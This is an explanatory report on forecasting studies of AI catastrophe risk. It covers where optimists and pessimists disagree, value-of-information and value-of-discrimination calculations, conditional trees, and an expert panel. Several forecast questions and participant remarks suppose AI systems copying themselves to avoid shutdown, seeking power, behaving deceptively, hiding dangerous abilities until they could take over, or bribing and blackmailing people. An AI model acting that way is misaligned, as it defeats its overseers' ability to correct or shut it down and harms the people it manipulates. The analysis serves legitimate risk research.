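The two sides' forecasts of very capable AI by 2100 were almost the same, at 88% for the median pessimist and 90% for the median optimist. But when the institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median pessimist said 2045 and the median optimist said 2450. Three optimists said it would never happen.

The optimists expected powerful AI this century but human control for several more. To find out how they reconciled these views, the organisers studied their written reasons and interviewed three of them. Some expected a long tail of important tasks that still needed people, as had happened with self-driving cars. Others thought that physical skill would lag far behind thinking, or that useful training data would run short. Cost or deliberate policy might also keep powerful AI out of wide use. The optimists' median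 probability that powerful AI would be developed but not widely deployed by 2100 was 20.4%, compared with the pessimists' 4%. One pessimist replied that an AI wouldn't need robots, because it could bribe or blackmail people and act through computer systems.

The longer-term question on economic growth asked whether world output would exceed its previous peak by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The pessimists' median probability was 43% and the optimists' was 2%. The two groups' forecasts did not overlap, as the lowest among the pessimists was 15% and the highest among the optimists was 11.2%. As with the earlier disagreements about growth, most of the period in question lay beyond the next few years.

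The groups were closer to agreement on a wider set of harms over a thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in well-being in the median country to below 4 on a ten-point scale. The median country in 2020–2022 was Bolivia, at about 5.7.

| When AI first causes one of these harms | Pessimists | Optimists |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
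| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies a total risk of 40% for the pessimists and 30% for the optimists, and the institute emphasises these figures. The optimists' first three medians add up to about 40%, since medians for separate periods don't have to sum to the overall figure. By either measure, the two groups differ mainly on timing.

But this agreement covers the whole set of harms and may not extend to extinction. For the years before 2100, the institute asked about each harm separately, and the median probability that AI would intentionally wipe out humanity was 12% for pessimists and 0.02% for optimists. The optimists were more worried about widespread misery caused by people misusing AI, such as a global surveillance state, at 4% against 2%. The institute didn't ask about extinction alone for the later centuries, so the two sides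 might still disagree about it by a factor of hundreds. Nobody has shown any skill at forecasting a thousand years ahead, which is another reason for caution about the agreement.

Both sides expect AI to become very capable, so another impressive ability would be a poor near-term test of who is right. Signs that people are losing control of important decisions to AI would be a better test, because the median pessimist expects that loss of control to be complete by 2045 and the median optimist expects it to take four centuries longer.

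### Differences that go beyond AI

The optimists generally assumed that the world changes slowly and that detailed theories about its future are usually wrong. The pessimists were more willing to trust an argument with several steps. They often started from what happened to other species after humans arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the optimists applied this to the claim that humanity would die out, and the pessimists to the claim that it would survive alongside something smarter.

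One pessimist attributed the disagreement to different assumptions about the default outcome. In this account, optimists assume humanity will survive unless several things all go wrong, while pessimists assume it will die out unless several things all go right. Each side then multiplies the probabilities of its conditions. The choice of default can change the answer even if both sides assign the same probabilities. With five independent conditions, each with a 50% chance of being met, the chance of catastrophe is about 3% if catastrophe requires all five and about 97% if survival requires all five.

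Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disputed whether this was a difference in worldview. One pointed out that the pessimists might trust long arguments only about AI, which would look more like special pleading. Another thought the pessimists had to rely on long arguments, because anyone who predicts a break with the past must explain why the future will be different, while their opponents can point to history. A third accepted that explanation but said it didn't help the pessimists, because long arguments about the future usually fail, and one that couldn't persuade forecasters with good records was probably not strong enough to be an exception.

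The study can't settle this because it covered the two groups' views on only one subject. The worldview explanation would be stronger if the same pessimists also trusted long theoretical arguments on subjects such as economics or disease, and their record there would show whether trusting such arguments had led them to accurate predictions. The institute says it would like to study this.

### Selection and funding

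The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the gap between 0.1% and 25% is not evidence of how common either view is. In a group of 11, the median is one person's answer, so recruiting one or two different people could have changed many of the near-term figures by several percentage points.

Most of the optimists qualified through their forecasting records, and most of the pessimists through their knowledge of AI and their ability to explain the case for concern. Some of the apparent disagreement between optimists and pessimists may therefore be a difference between generalist forecasters and specialists. For example, a superforecaster might habitually give low probabilities to dramatic events in any subject. A study with optimistic AI researchers and pessimistic superforecasters could separate the effect of background from that of views on AI, but this one had only two experts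 among its optimists and no one recruited as a superforecaster among its pessimists.

Open Philanthropy paid for the study and suggested pessimists to take part. Its staff also recommended the optimists' reading, and its researchers were to judge whether AI had caused any future catastrophe. If this involvement helped either side persuade the other, it helped the pessimists, which makes it more striking that the optimists' views held steady. However, specialists from outside Open Philanthropy's community might have proposed questions about other early signs of danger, and the study can't show how those questions would have divided the groups.

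The essay *the rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* says the study explained its numbers better than other forecasting work, but that readers still can't use its cruxes to improve their own models of the world. The criticism is fair for the 33 short questions, since ten minutes left little time to explain a forecast. On the longer questions, participants wrote enough for a reader to follow their reasoning. One optimist, for example, feared that a single mistake could release an "AGI virus" that nobody could detect.

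## How much each 2023 question would change minds

In the 2023 study, Rosenberg and colleagues used participants' forecasts to calculate two quantities for each question. Value of information (VOI) is how much a person expects the answer to change their estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Value of discrimination (VOD) is how much the answer should, on average, shrink the disagreement between two people.

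A question can have a high VOI for one person and still widen the disagreement between two people. Suppose a pessimist would find some piece of good news very reassuring and an optimist would ignore it. If the news never comes, the pessimist becomes more worried and the optimist's view doesn't change.

### Value of information

To measure the size of a change in someone's estimate, the study uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a yes-or-no event it is:

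divergence = new × log(new / old) + (1 − new) × log((1 − new) / (1 − old))

Here "old" and "new" are the person's estimates before and after learning the answer, and logarithms are base 10. The divergence is zero if the estimate stays the same and positive if it moves in either direction. Under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. If the new estimate is right, the divergence is the average improvement in score from using it instead of the old one.

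VOI weights the two possible changes by the person's own forecast:

VOI = P(yes) × divergence after a yes + P(no) × divergence after a no

In an example from the study, Alice puts catastrophe at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. A yes would raise her estimate to 28% and a no would lower it to 15.7%. The divergences are 0.00797 and 0.00267, so the question's VOI for her is:

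0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 ≈ 0.0045

This number means little until it is compared with the most informative question possible, which is whether AI will in fact cause a catastrophe. The answer to that would move Alice to 0% or 100%. Its VOI equals the entropy of her present estimate, a measure of how uncertain she is:

−0.20 × log(0.20) − 0.80 × log(0.80) ≈ 0.217

Her question scores 2.08% of that maximum, so knowing the outcome for certain would be about 48 times as informative. It is still a good question by the study's standards.

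The share of the maximum is often more useful than the raw figure. Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure partly because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than a move from 15% to 18%. The raw divergence, however, is almost nine times as large for the second move as for the first. Dividing it by each person's maximum makes the first move count about six times as much as the second.

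### The questions each side cared about

The table gives the median share of the maximum for each side's five best questions that resolve by 2030, as the study ranked them.

| Event by 2030 | Pessimists | Optimists |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of catastrophe | 2.43% | 0.00% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 2.04% | 0.00% |
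| Evaluators find that AI can plan to copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown (short question) | 1.74% | 0.05% |
| Experts agree on a solution to alignment in principle | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| The same finding by evaluators (longer question) | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament puts the risk from AI at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters are 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0.00% | 0.45% |
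| AI, acting on its own, changes or heavily influences a democratic election | 0.09% | 0.03% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power | 0.38% | 0.04% |
| America and China join an international body that promotes AI safety standards | 0.71% | 0.03% |

Pessimists mostly wanted to know whether researchers would make progress on alignment. Optimists doubted that anything could kill everyone and that AI would seek power unprompted, so they were more interested in lethal technology and in AI systems that misbehaved. Rosenberg and colleagues found no overlap between the two groups' lists of questions and concluded that settling one side's uncertainties would do little to persuade the other.

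That conclusion depends partly on their choice of ranking. They ordered the questions by median raw VOI, which puts the longer question about evaluators eighth among the optimists' questions for 2030, but it comes second by median share of the maximum. So the two sides share at least one important question, and their forecasts on it were far apart.

No single question was worth much to the median person on either side. Each person's own best question was worth more, with a median of 5.29% of the maximum among pessimists and 9.53% among optimists. For an optimist whose risk estimate is 1%, a question would be worth about 9.5% if it asked about an event with a 20% chance that would raise their estimate to 3.4% if it happened and lower it to 0.4% if it didn't. The best question differed from person to person, which is one reason the group medians for single questions are so low. Chance has probably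 inflated the best-question figures, because each person's best is the highest of several dozen rough estimates.

With only 11 people on each side, the rankings are also uncertain. The researchers tested them by repeatedly drawing new groups of 11 at random from the same participants, allowing repeats. The pessimists' top questions nearly always stayed near the top. The question about superforecasters ranked above each of the optimists' other questions in about three-quarters of the draws, but much of the order below it could be due to chance. Four of the 13 sets of forecasts that the organisers discarded were for the superforecaster question.

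### Unlikely events with large effects

An event that would greatly change people's estimates can still have a low VOI if they think it very unlikely. The median optimist would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two successive disasters by 2030, the second much larger than the first. But they gave this only a 0.25% chance, so they expected to learn almost nothing from the question. Similarly, some unlikely events would reassure pessimists. One was the development of a language model that would never describe violence, whatever anyone typed, and whose makers could explain in theory why it wouldn't. The median pessimist would then lower their estimate to 8%, mainly because it would mean that researchers understood such models far better than they did in 2023.

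Answers about such events were unstable. When pessimists spent about ten minutes on the question about two disasters, their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe if the answer turned out to be yes was 37%. When they spent about an hour, it was 17%, lower than their starting estimate of 25%. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. Some pessimists presumably thought that early disasters would frighten governments into action, and others that the disasters would show how little control anyone had. Because the answers varied so much, the median is weak evidence of how pessimists as a group would respond.

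### Reliance on one's own side

The top question for each side was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The pessimists' question named five alignment researchers: Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. If three of them halved their estimates, the median pessimist's estimate would fall to 6%. Seven of the nine optimists who answered the question wouldn't change their own estimates, and the other two would become less worried.

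One optimist, under the alias Gus, explained that these researchers' thinking seemed very different from Gus's own. They hadn't persuaded Gus in 2023, so Gus saw no reason to follow them if they later changed their minds, though that would depend on their reasons. Pessimists were a little more open to the other side's authorities. The question about superforecasters had 0.43% of the maximum value to the median pessimist, which was less than half its value to the median optimist but more than zero.

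Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that participants were planning to copy their peers. If people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds by 2030, something has probably happened that would change yours too. If you think their reasoning is poor, they might have changed their minds for poor reasons. This is sensible for each individual, but questions about whether other people will change their minds are nearly useless for settling the dispute, because neither side learns what the persuasive event would be.

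The optimists' question is also partly circular, because most of the optimists were superforecasters from the tournament and so were to some extent predicting their own views. Even if the median superforecaster's estimate reached 5% or more, the median optimist in the study would only go up to 1%.

### Six questions that would change nothing

For six questions, the VOI was zero for the median person on both sides, which means that at least half of each group wouldn't have changed their estimate whatever the answer. The six events were:

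- American economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030.
- AI alone writes five review articles in well-cited journals and five apps that reach Apple's top ten.
- Researchers publish four peer-reviewed demonstrations of instrumental convergence.
- At least 40% of a panel of biologists, neuroscientists and other scientists agree that most sufficiently intelligent agents would seek to preserve themselves and gain resources.
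- Voters of one American party become at least twice as likely as the other's to call AI a top priority.
- The American government requires testing of AI before release.

The sides' forecasts on two of these questions, required testing and the demonstrations, were among the furthest apart in the study. Each would have made a good bet, but the loser would have had no reason to reconsider the risk of extinction. The two sides had the same median forecast on the party question, so it was neither a good bet nor a crux.

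Participants' brief notes explain some of the zeros. More than half of each group thought American growth had little to do with AI risk. Several also said that 4% growth wouldn't be very surprising, since the economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s. Others saw such growth as evidence in both directions, because it might show that AI was obedient enough to be useful or that it was becoming powerful.

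The zero for the demonstrations was more surprising, because both sides thought instrumental convergence mattered. The problem was the question's wording. Ume, a pessimist, thought such behaviour would be easy to demonstrate, so four papers wouldn't prove much. Gus had already reviewed a paper that claimed to have found it. Wesley, another pessimist, said the answer depended entirely on who judged what counted, which made the forecast "essentially meaningless". The question about evaluators tested a similar idea with a stricter standard and was among the most informative in the study.

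Most participants seem to have answered by imagining the whole world in which each event had happened. A testing law might reduce the danger, but a government might pass one only because AI had become alarming. A participant who gave both effects equal weight would not change their estimate, so a zero for required testing doesn't mean that participants thought testing was useless.

People may also be poor judges of what would change their minds. Pessimists generally didn't expect new policies to affect their estimates much, but three of them had already lowered their estimates during the study because of the political and public response to AI. The VOI figures are based on participants' own expectations, so they may be too low, at least for policy questions.

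Even some questions about events that sound frightening had almost no VOI. One was whether, before 2030, at least half of the ten costliest cyberattacks would rely on AI and some breach would kill or injure at least 100 people. Its VOI was zero for the median optimist and close to zero for the median pessimist.

### Value of discrimination

VOD compares two people. It starts from how much they disagree now, which the study measures by adding the KL divergence from the first person's estimate to the second's and the divergence in the other direction. For two estimates *p* and *q*, the sum simplifies to:

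disagreement = (*p* − *q*) × (log odds of *p* − log odds of *q*)

This is the score one person would gain by adopting the other's estimate if the other were right, plus the score the other would gain in the reverse case. VOD is the expected fall in this quantity:

VOD = disagreement now − (P(yes) × disagreement after a yes + P(no) × disagreement after a no)

A question with a positive VOD is a convergent crux, because on average its answer will bring the two people closer, while one with a negative VOD is a divergent crux. The two people usually disagree about P(yes) as well, so the researchers combine their forecasts by taking the geometric mean of their odds.

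The longer question about evaluators is called the "ARC Evals" question, after the former name of METR, the group whose evaluations it mentions. The worked example for this question uses Blake, an optimist, and Yael, a pessimist. Blake gave a 15% chance that evaluators would find the three abilities by the end of 2030, and Yael gave 31.5%. These are odds of 0.176 and 0.460, with a geometric mean of 0.285, which is a probability of 22.17%. The table shows how their estimates of catastrophe would change.

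| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.4928 |
| If evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.6961 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.4010 |

The expected disagreement after the answer is:

0.2217 × 0.6961 + 0.7783 × 0.4010 ≈ 0.4664

That is 5.35% less than the current 0.4928. This is the median result for the question across all 121 pairs of an optimist and a pessimist, and it is the basis for the study's headline claim that one of its best questions would close about 5% of the gap.

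Rosenberg and colleagues also say that the gap between Blake and Yael would shrink from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48. They seem to have reached this figure by taking 5.35% off 22.7. A plain weighted average of the two possible gaps gives a slightly smaller fall:

0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7

By either method, the most useful question in the study would bring these two people only about one percentage point closer.

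### Why the best convergent crux works mostly by reassurance

This convergent crux would bring Blake, the optimist, and Yael, the pessimist, closer together by reassuring Yael rather than alarming Blake. If evaluators find the abilities, Yael's estimate rises by 7.6 points and Blake's by 0.02, so the gap widens. If they find nothing, Yael's falls by 3.5 points and the gap narrows by nearly as much. The narrowing is smaller than the widening but, on the pooled forecast, three and a half times as likely.

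If evaluators found no sign of these abilities after years of progress, the median pessimist's estimate would fall from 25% to 22.78%. The median optimist's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators did find them. But the optimist gave that a 1% chance, so it contributes little to the expected change in the optimist's estimate.

This expected convergence comes from using the pooled forecast, which gives the alarming result a somewhat lower probability than Yael's 31.5%. Yael can't expect to be reassured on average, because Yael's estimates after a yes and after a no, weighted by that 31.5%, must average out to the current 22.9%. The expected disagreement with Blake stays almost the same if 31.5% is the right probability, and falls by almost 10% if Blake's 15% is right.

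If any two people give an event the same probability, learning whether it happened can't reduce their disagreement on average by this measure. Each person's possible future estimates, weighted by the probability of each outcome, average out to their present estimate. Because both people use the same weights, the gap between them must average at least its present size. A question can therefore be a convergent crux only if the two people forecast it differently. Both sides, for example, gave a 5% chance to a solution to alignment. That question was among the most informative for pessimists, but the answer would slightly increase the median pair's disagreement on average.

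### What participants would make of the evaluators' finding

The "ARC Evals" question, counting its short and longer versions, was the strongest convergent crux for 49 of the 121 pairs. The next best, whether an AI would write and release better AI software without being asked, was strongest for only seven. Another strong question was whether the computing power needed to match the best result on a major test would fall a hundredfold within a month. Nearly everyone agreed that either a finding of dangerous abilities or such a sudden gain in efficiency would be a bad sign.

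If evaluators found the abilities, two optimists would raise their estimates to 5%, Gus from 0.5% and Kim from 0.02%. Gus reasoned that such a finding would mean people were building systems that were hard to control and on their way to acting independently. James, another optimist, gave it less weight. He argued that the abilities might be present only in a weak form, that the question didn't require the AI to use them outside a test or to harm anyone, and that a positive finding would probably lead people to work harder on safeguards.

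Five pessimists would raise their estimates by between 5 and 20 points. Two would lower theirs, one from 25% to 17% and the other, Ume, from 60% to 3%. Ume thought that nobody would sensibly run such a test on a powerful AI in an open environment. If somebody did and the AI revealed that it could evade shutdown, Ume thought it was probably on humanity's side, because a hostile AI with that ability would be foolish to reveal it while it still had little chance of taking over. Other pessimists thought a positive result would show that evaluations were working, or that it would push governments to act.

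Some of these differences may come from people imagining different events. Someone who expects dangerous AI may picture a system that holds out against a determined government, while someone who doesn't may picture a laboratory test that technically meets the criteria. Both might react the same way to an actual finding. A more precise question would reduce this problem and make the VOD figures a better guide to what people will do.

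The researchers also calculated how much each side should expect the other to learn. For the optimists, they kept the optimists' own possible changes of estimate but weighted them by the pessimists' forecasts of the event. This raises the optimists' median VOI for the "ARC Evals" question about 120-fold, because pessimists think a positive finding is far more likely. A pessimist could therefore reasonably expect optimists to change their minds more than the optimists themselves expect. An optimist could reply that the pessimist overestimates the chance of a positive finding, and the two could bet on it.

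### The strongest divergent crux

The question that would most increase disagreement was whether alignment researchers would halve their estimates of catastrophe. The median pair for this question was Riley, a pessimist who put the risk of catastrophe at 30%, and Claire, an optimist who put it at one in a billion. Riley saw a 20% chance of a halving, and would lower the 30% estimate to 15% if it happened or raise it to 33.8% if it didn't. Claire saw a 1% chance of a halving and wouldn't change her estimate either way.

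Their pooled forecast is 4.8%, so the researchers probably won't change their minds, in which case Riley becomes more worried and Claire's view stays the same. By the study's measure, the expected disagreement grows by 10.33%, which Rosenberg and colleagues translate into a widening of the gap from 30 points to 33.1. A plain weighted average gives 32.9.

Claire's estimate matches one that a participant later called a typing error and corrected to one in a million. With the corrected figure, the expected increase would be 10.8%, so the error made little difference.

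Riley's and Claire's forecasts for the event were far apart, as a convergent crux requires, but the event would be good news. When the optimist would barely react to the answer, disagreement tends to shrink if the pessimist gives the alarming answer a higher probability than the optimist does, and to grow if the pessimist gives the reassuring answer a higher probability. The table compares four pairs.

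| Question | Pessimist's and optimist's forecasts | Pessimist's estimate after a yes and after a no | Expected change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find dangerous abilities (Riley and Flint) | 55% and 1% | 35% and 24% | −23% |
| Evaluators find dangerous abilities (Yael and Blake) | 31.5% and 15% | 30.5% and 19% | −5% |
| A robot assembles a complex model car (Yael and Flint) | 33% and 75% | 21% and 16% | +10% |
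| Alignment researchers halve their estimates (Riley and Claire) | 20% and 1% | 15% and 34% | +10% |

Flint, an optimist, strongly expected the robot to succeed and would not have become more worried if it did. The pooled forecast therefore implied that Yael would probably become more worried while Flint stayed at 1.1%. For the median pair, the question was a convergent crux, because pessimists usually thought the robot more likely to succeed than optimists did. Whether a question brings people together depends on the pair as well as the question, so a public bet on the robot would have helped some pairs agree and moved others further apart.

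Policy questions tended to increase disagreement for the same reason as the question about researchers. All the pessimists would have been reassured if the American government had adopted at least four of the twelve policies on Muehlhauser's list, and their median forecast for this was much higher than the optimists'. The median optimist would hardly have changed their mind. The expected disagreement for the median pair grew by 7.1%, the second largest increase among questions that resolve by 2030.

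### Economic growth above 15% a year

The question about explosive growth, which runs to 2070, had the highest value of information (VOI) for pessimists, at 8.93% of the maximum. For the median optimist, its VOI was only 0.02%. Participants disagreed about what such growth would mean, which seems to make the question less suitable for a bet, even though the two sides' forecasts didn't overlap.

| If such growth happened, the participant would | Pessimists | Optimists | Total |
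|---|---|---|---|
| Worry more about catastrophe | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Worry less | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Keep the same estimate | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Vincent and Stella, both pessimists, disagreed about what rapid growth would imply. Vincent thought it would show that AI capable of destroying the world was near, because such AI would have a lot in common with economically useful AI. Vincent's estimate would be 60% if the growth happened and 13.9% if it didn't, while Stella's would be 1% and 19.8%. Stella pointed out that the question's rules excluded anything produced by AI outside human control. Growth that met those rules would therefore show that people had learned to control very powerful systems, and a later catastrophe would require their methods to fail on an even more powerful one.

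These figures imply that Vincent started at about 30% and Stella at about 10%. The VOI formula gives the question almost the same value for both, 19% of the maximum for Vincent and 18% for Stella, because it measures how far an estimate would move, regardless of direction. Without the growth, Stella would become the more worried of the two.

The optimists were similarly divided, but their estimates would shift less. Ash would go from 0.1% to 0.5% if the growth happened, and Dean from 1% to 0.7%. Flint saw hardly any connection, because Flint thought extinction would come from badly misaligned AI, which might or might not follow a boom. The question was one of the strongest divergent cruxes in the study, with an expected increase in disagreement of 5.34% for the median pair.

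The earlier disagreements about growth, between Christiano and Yudkowsky and in the 2022 tournament, were mostly about whether it would happen. The 2023 answers suggest that people betting on growth would also need to agree in advance whether it would be good or bad news. They might disagree less about that if the question counted output from AI that nobody controlled, since Stella found growth reassuring largely because the question excluded such output.

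## Conditional trees and the expert panel that followed

The 2023 study asked how people would react to one event at a time, while another Forecasting Research Institute project, begun in 2022, also asked about combinations of events. Its researchers built conditional trees, which are diagrams of events that lead towards or away from some outcome, with the outcome's probability at the end of each path. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to human extinction caused by AI before 2100, defining extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000.

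### From an interview to a question

The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction and then suggested events, usually by 2030, that would raise it a lot. Each event was supposed to have at least a 10% chance of happening, but people still tended to propose dramatic, unlikely ones. The interviewee chose the best event, estimated the risk of extinction if it happened, and looked further along the same path, often to 2050 and 2070. Anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions would earn $1,000.

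Most of the ideas were too vague to forecast. One expert imagined an administrative system in which AI denied many people control of their lives, with an inadequate public response. The researchers turned this into a question with five thresholds. The answer would be yes if, for example, AI systems in one country froze the assets of 1% of the population for a year, or cut more than 10% off from parts of the internet for three months. The final wording left out the inadequate response. A government that used AI for ordinary censorship might meet the question's criteria, though this differs considerably from AI escaping human control.

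The team wrote 75 questions in all. Eight optimists who had taken part in the 2023 study spent about a minute on each. The team then chose 11 for closer study and later added two more, and the optimists spent about 20 minutes on each of these. Eleven pessimists from the 2023 study's list of candidates each answered a random few, so each question they saw had only four to six pessimistic forecasters.

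### Comparison with public forecasting sites

McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by its share of the maximum value of information, as in the 2023 study. They compared their 13 questions with ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the forecasting sites.

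The best of the popular questions, which scored 0.28%, asked whether OpenAI would announce by mid-2027 that it had solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence. Questions about AI films and chess scored zero. People on these sites mostly choose questions that interest them, so it is unsurprising that a deliberate search for signs of extinction did better. Only the optimists rated both sets, so the comparison doesn't show whether pessimists would also prefer the new questions.

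The top question for 2030, about AI shutting people out of public life, had an average score of 3.55% among optimists. Most of that came from one person, for whom the question scored 25%. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The average score among the other seven optimists was about 0.5%, which is still higher than the score of any popular question.

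The ranking within the new set is much less reliable. For the 2030 questions, scores from the one-minute and 20-minute forecasts had a correlation of only 0.03. One question was whether revenue from deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, would double every two years. Every optimist who gave a quick forecast on it thought the answer was irrelevant to extinction, but after longer thought, they ranked the question second.

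For pessimists, questions about 2050 and 2070 scored 5.9% on average, while questions about 2030 scored 0.63%. Their highest-scoring question, at 14.7%, was whether there would still be no AI system by 2070 that was both highly capable and aligned. The optimists' two averages were much closer to each other, at 1.5% for the later questions and 1.2% for 2030. Pessimists therefore expected to learn much more from the later questions, which resolve too late for a near-term test.

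The two sides would also respond to the 2070 question in opposite directions. If no such system existed, pessimists would on average multiply their estimates of extinction risk by 1.5, while optimists would multiply theirs by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the optimists took the absence of aligned AI as a sign that nobody had built AI that capable.

### One branch of the optimists' tree

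In early 2024, seven of the optimists forecast every combination of four alarming events. In one branch of the resulting tree, two of these events occur. First, by 2030, a panel of biologists judges that someone could probably create a pathogen capable of threatening extinction within 70 years, and enough of them think it could cost less than $5 million. Then, by 2050, AI systems unintentionally kill more than a million people, and experts conclude that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the risk of a repeat.

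The optimists gave a 2.82% chance that both would happen. Their average estimate of extinction would then rise from 0.94% to 6.21%, which is about 2.8 bits of evidence. The branch's contribution to their overall estimate is:

0.0282 × 0.0621 ≈ 0.00175

That is 0.175 percentage points, or almost a fifth of the 0.94%, from less than 3% of possible futures. If the two events don't both happen, the remaining risk is:

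(0.0094 − 0.00175) / 0.9718 ≈ 0.0079

The most likely result is therefore a small fall, from 0.94% to 0.79%.

The other two events in the full tree were the lockout from public life and developers having to disable an expensive AI after it sought power. If all four happened, the optimists' estimate would rise 10.7-fold, to about 10%. This supports the suspicion that several bad events together would move optimists much further than any one of them. That would still be below the pessimists' existing average of 17%. The optimists' averages depend heavily on one person, whose estimate had risen from 1% to 4.2% since the previous survey.

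### Whether the two sides made different forecasts

The table shows each side's average forecasts for the 2030 questions and the average factor by which a yes answer would multiply their estimates of extinction risk.

| Event by 2030 | Pessimists' forecast | Optimists' forecast | Pessimists' factor | Optimists' factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a costly incident, developers or experts conclude that a leading company's AI behaved deceptively | 66% | 32% | 1.1 | 3.2 |
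| AI shuts many people out of public life | 37% | 16% | 1.9 | 13.4 |
| AI makes purchases on its own on a large scale | 54% | 35% | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| AI passes a strict Turing test set for a public bet | 57% | 43% | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| An AI arms race has no dominant winner | 38% | 39% | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Experts think extinction-level pathogens will be feasible and cheap | 25% | 39% | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Deep-learning revenue doubles every two years | 17% | 33% | 1.2 | 2.5 |

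The deception question would make a much more informative bet than Olympiad gold did, because the two forecasts are far apart and neither side thinks the event very unlikely. A yes would also roughly triple the optimists' estimates, though most would still be below 1%.

None of the seven pairs of forecasts differs by much more than a factor of two. In the 2023 study, the pessimists' median probability that evaluators would find dangerous abilities was 25 times the optimists'. The averages here aren't strictly comparable with those medians, and the samples are tiny, but there is no sign that the interviews turned up events on which the sides disagreed more. They did turn up events that mattered more to optimists than the usual public questions did. So far, better question-writing has mostly produced questions that are more informative within each side.

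The design may explain part of this. The interviewers asked people what would change their own minds, not what the other side would forecast differently. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* adds that people may disagree because they see the world differently, and that a shared list of conditional questions can miss this. It suggests adopting the structure of another person's model and filling in one's own probabilities. An optimist who did this with a pessimist's whole tree could find the step where their probabilities differ.

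The method also demands a lot from experts, who were willing to be interviewed but much less willing to rate questions afterwards. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to involve more people through Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), where anyone can forecast extinction assuming that one of four indicator events happens, and again assuming that it doesn't. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) collects weekly forecasts from several AI models, including how risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but Scott Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. Even if a model made good conditional forecasts, they would show how an event would change the model's own predictions, not what would persuade a particular optimist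 or pessimist.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of roughly monthly surveys. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) summarises answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks, a much broader group than the AI experts in the 2022 tournament.

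The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports that the first waves found few differences between experts and superforecasters. Where they differed, the experts expected more progress. The experts also expected much faster progress than the public did. By spring 2026, the superforecasters expected more progress than the experts on several questions. The table combines median forecasts and opinions from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

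| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest such tasks by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Share who expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

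The public's forecasts differ most from those of the other groups, but the differences don't match the division between optimists and pessimists. Members of the public expected slower progress and thought a major accident less likely, yet fewer of them expected AI to do good overall. The superforecasters had the highest figures for both accidents and benefits. A person's forecast of AI's capabilities is therefore a poor guide to how worried they are.

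Experts and superforecasters also moved closer together. In 2025 and again nine months later, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap.

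When the spring survey opened, AI could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours at 80% reliability. Before the survey closed, METR measured Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes, slightly above the public's forecast for the end of the year.

Experts and superforecasters barely differ on dangerous events in the near term. Both groups thought a major AI-driven accident, if it came by 2050, had a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives roughly a 16% chance of an accident by 2031 for experts and 18% for superforecasters, so an accident by then would provide less than 0.2 bits of evidence favoring one group over the other. Both also gave a 50% chance that the American, British or European authorities would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after that survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to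 two Anthropic models, but this didn't count because the company had already released them.

### How much the speed of progress matters

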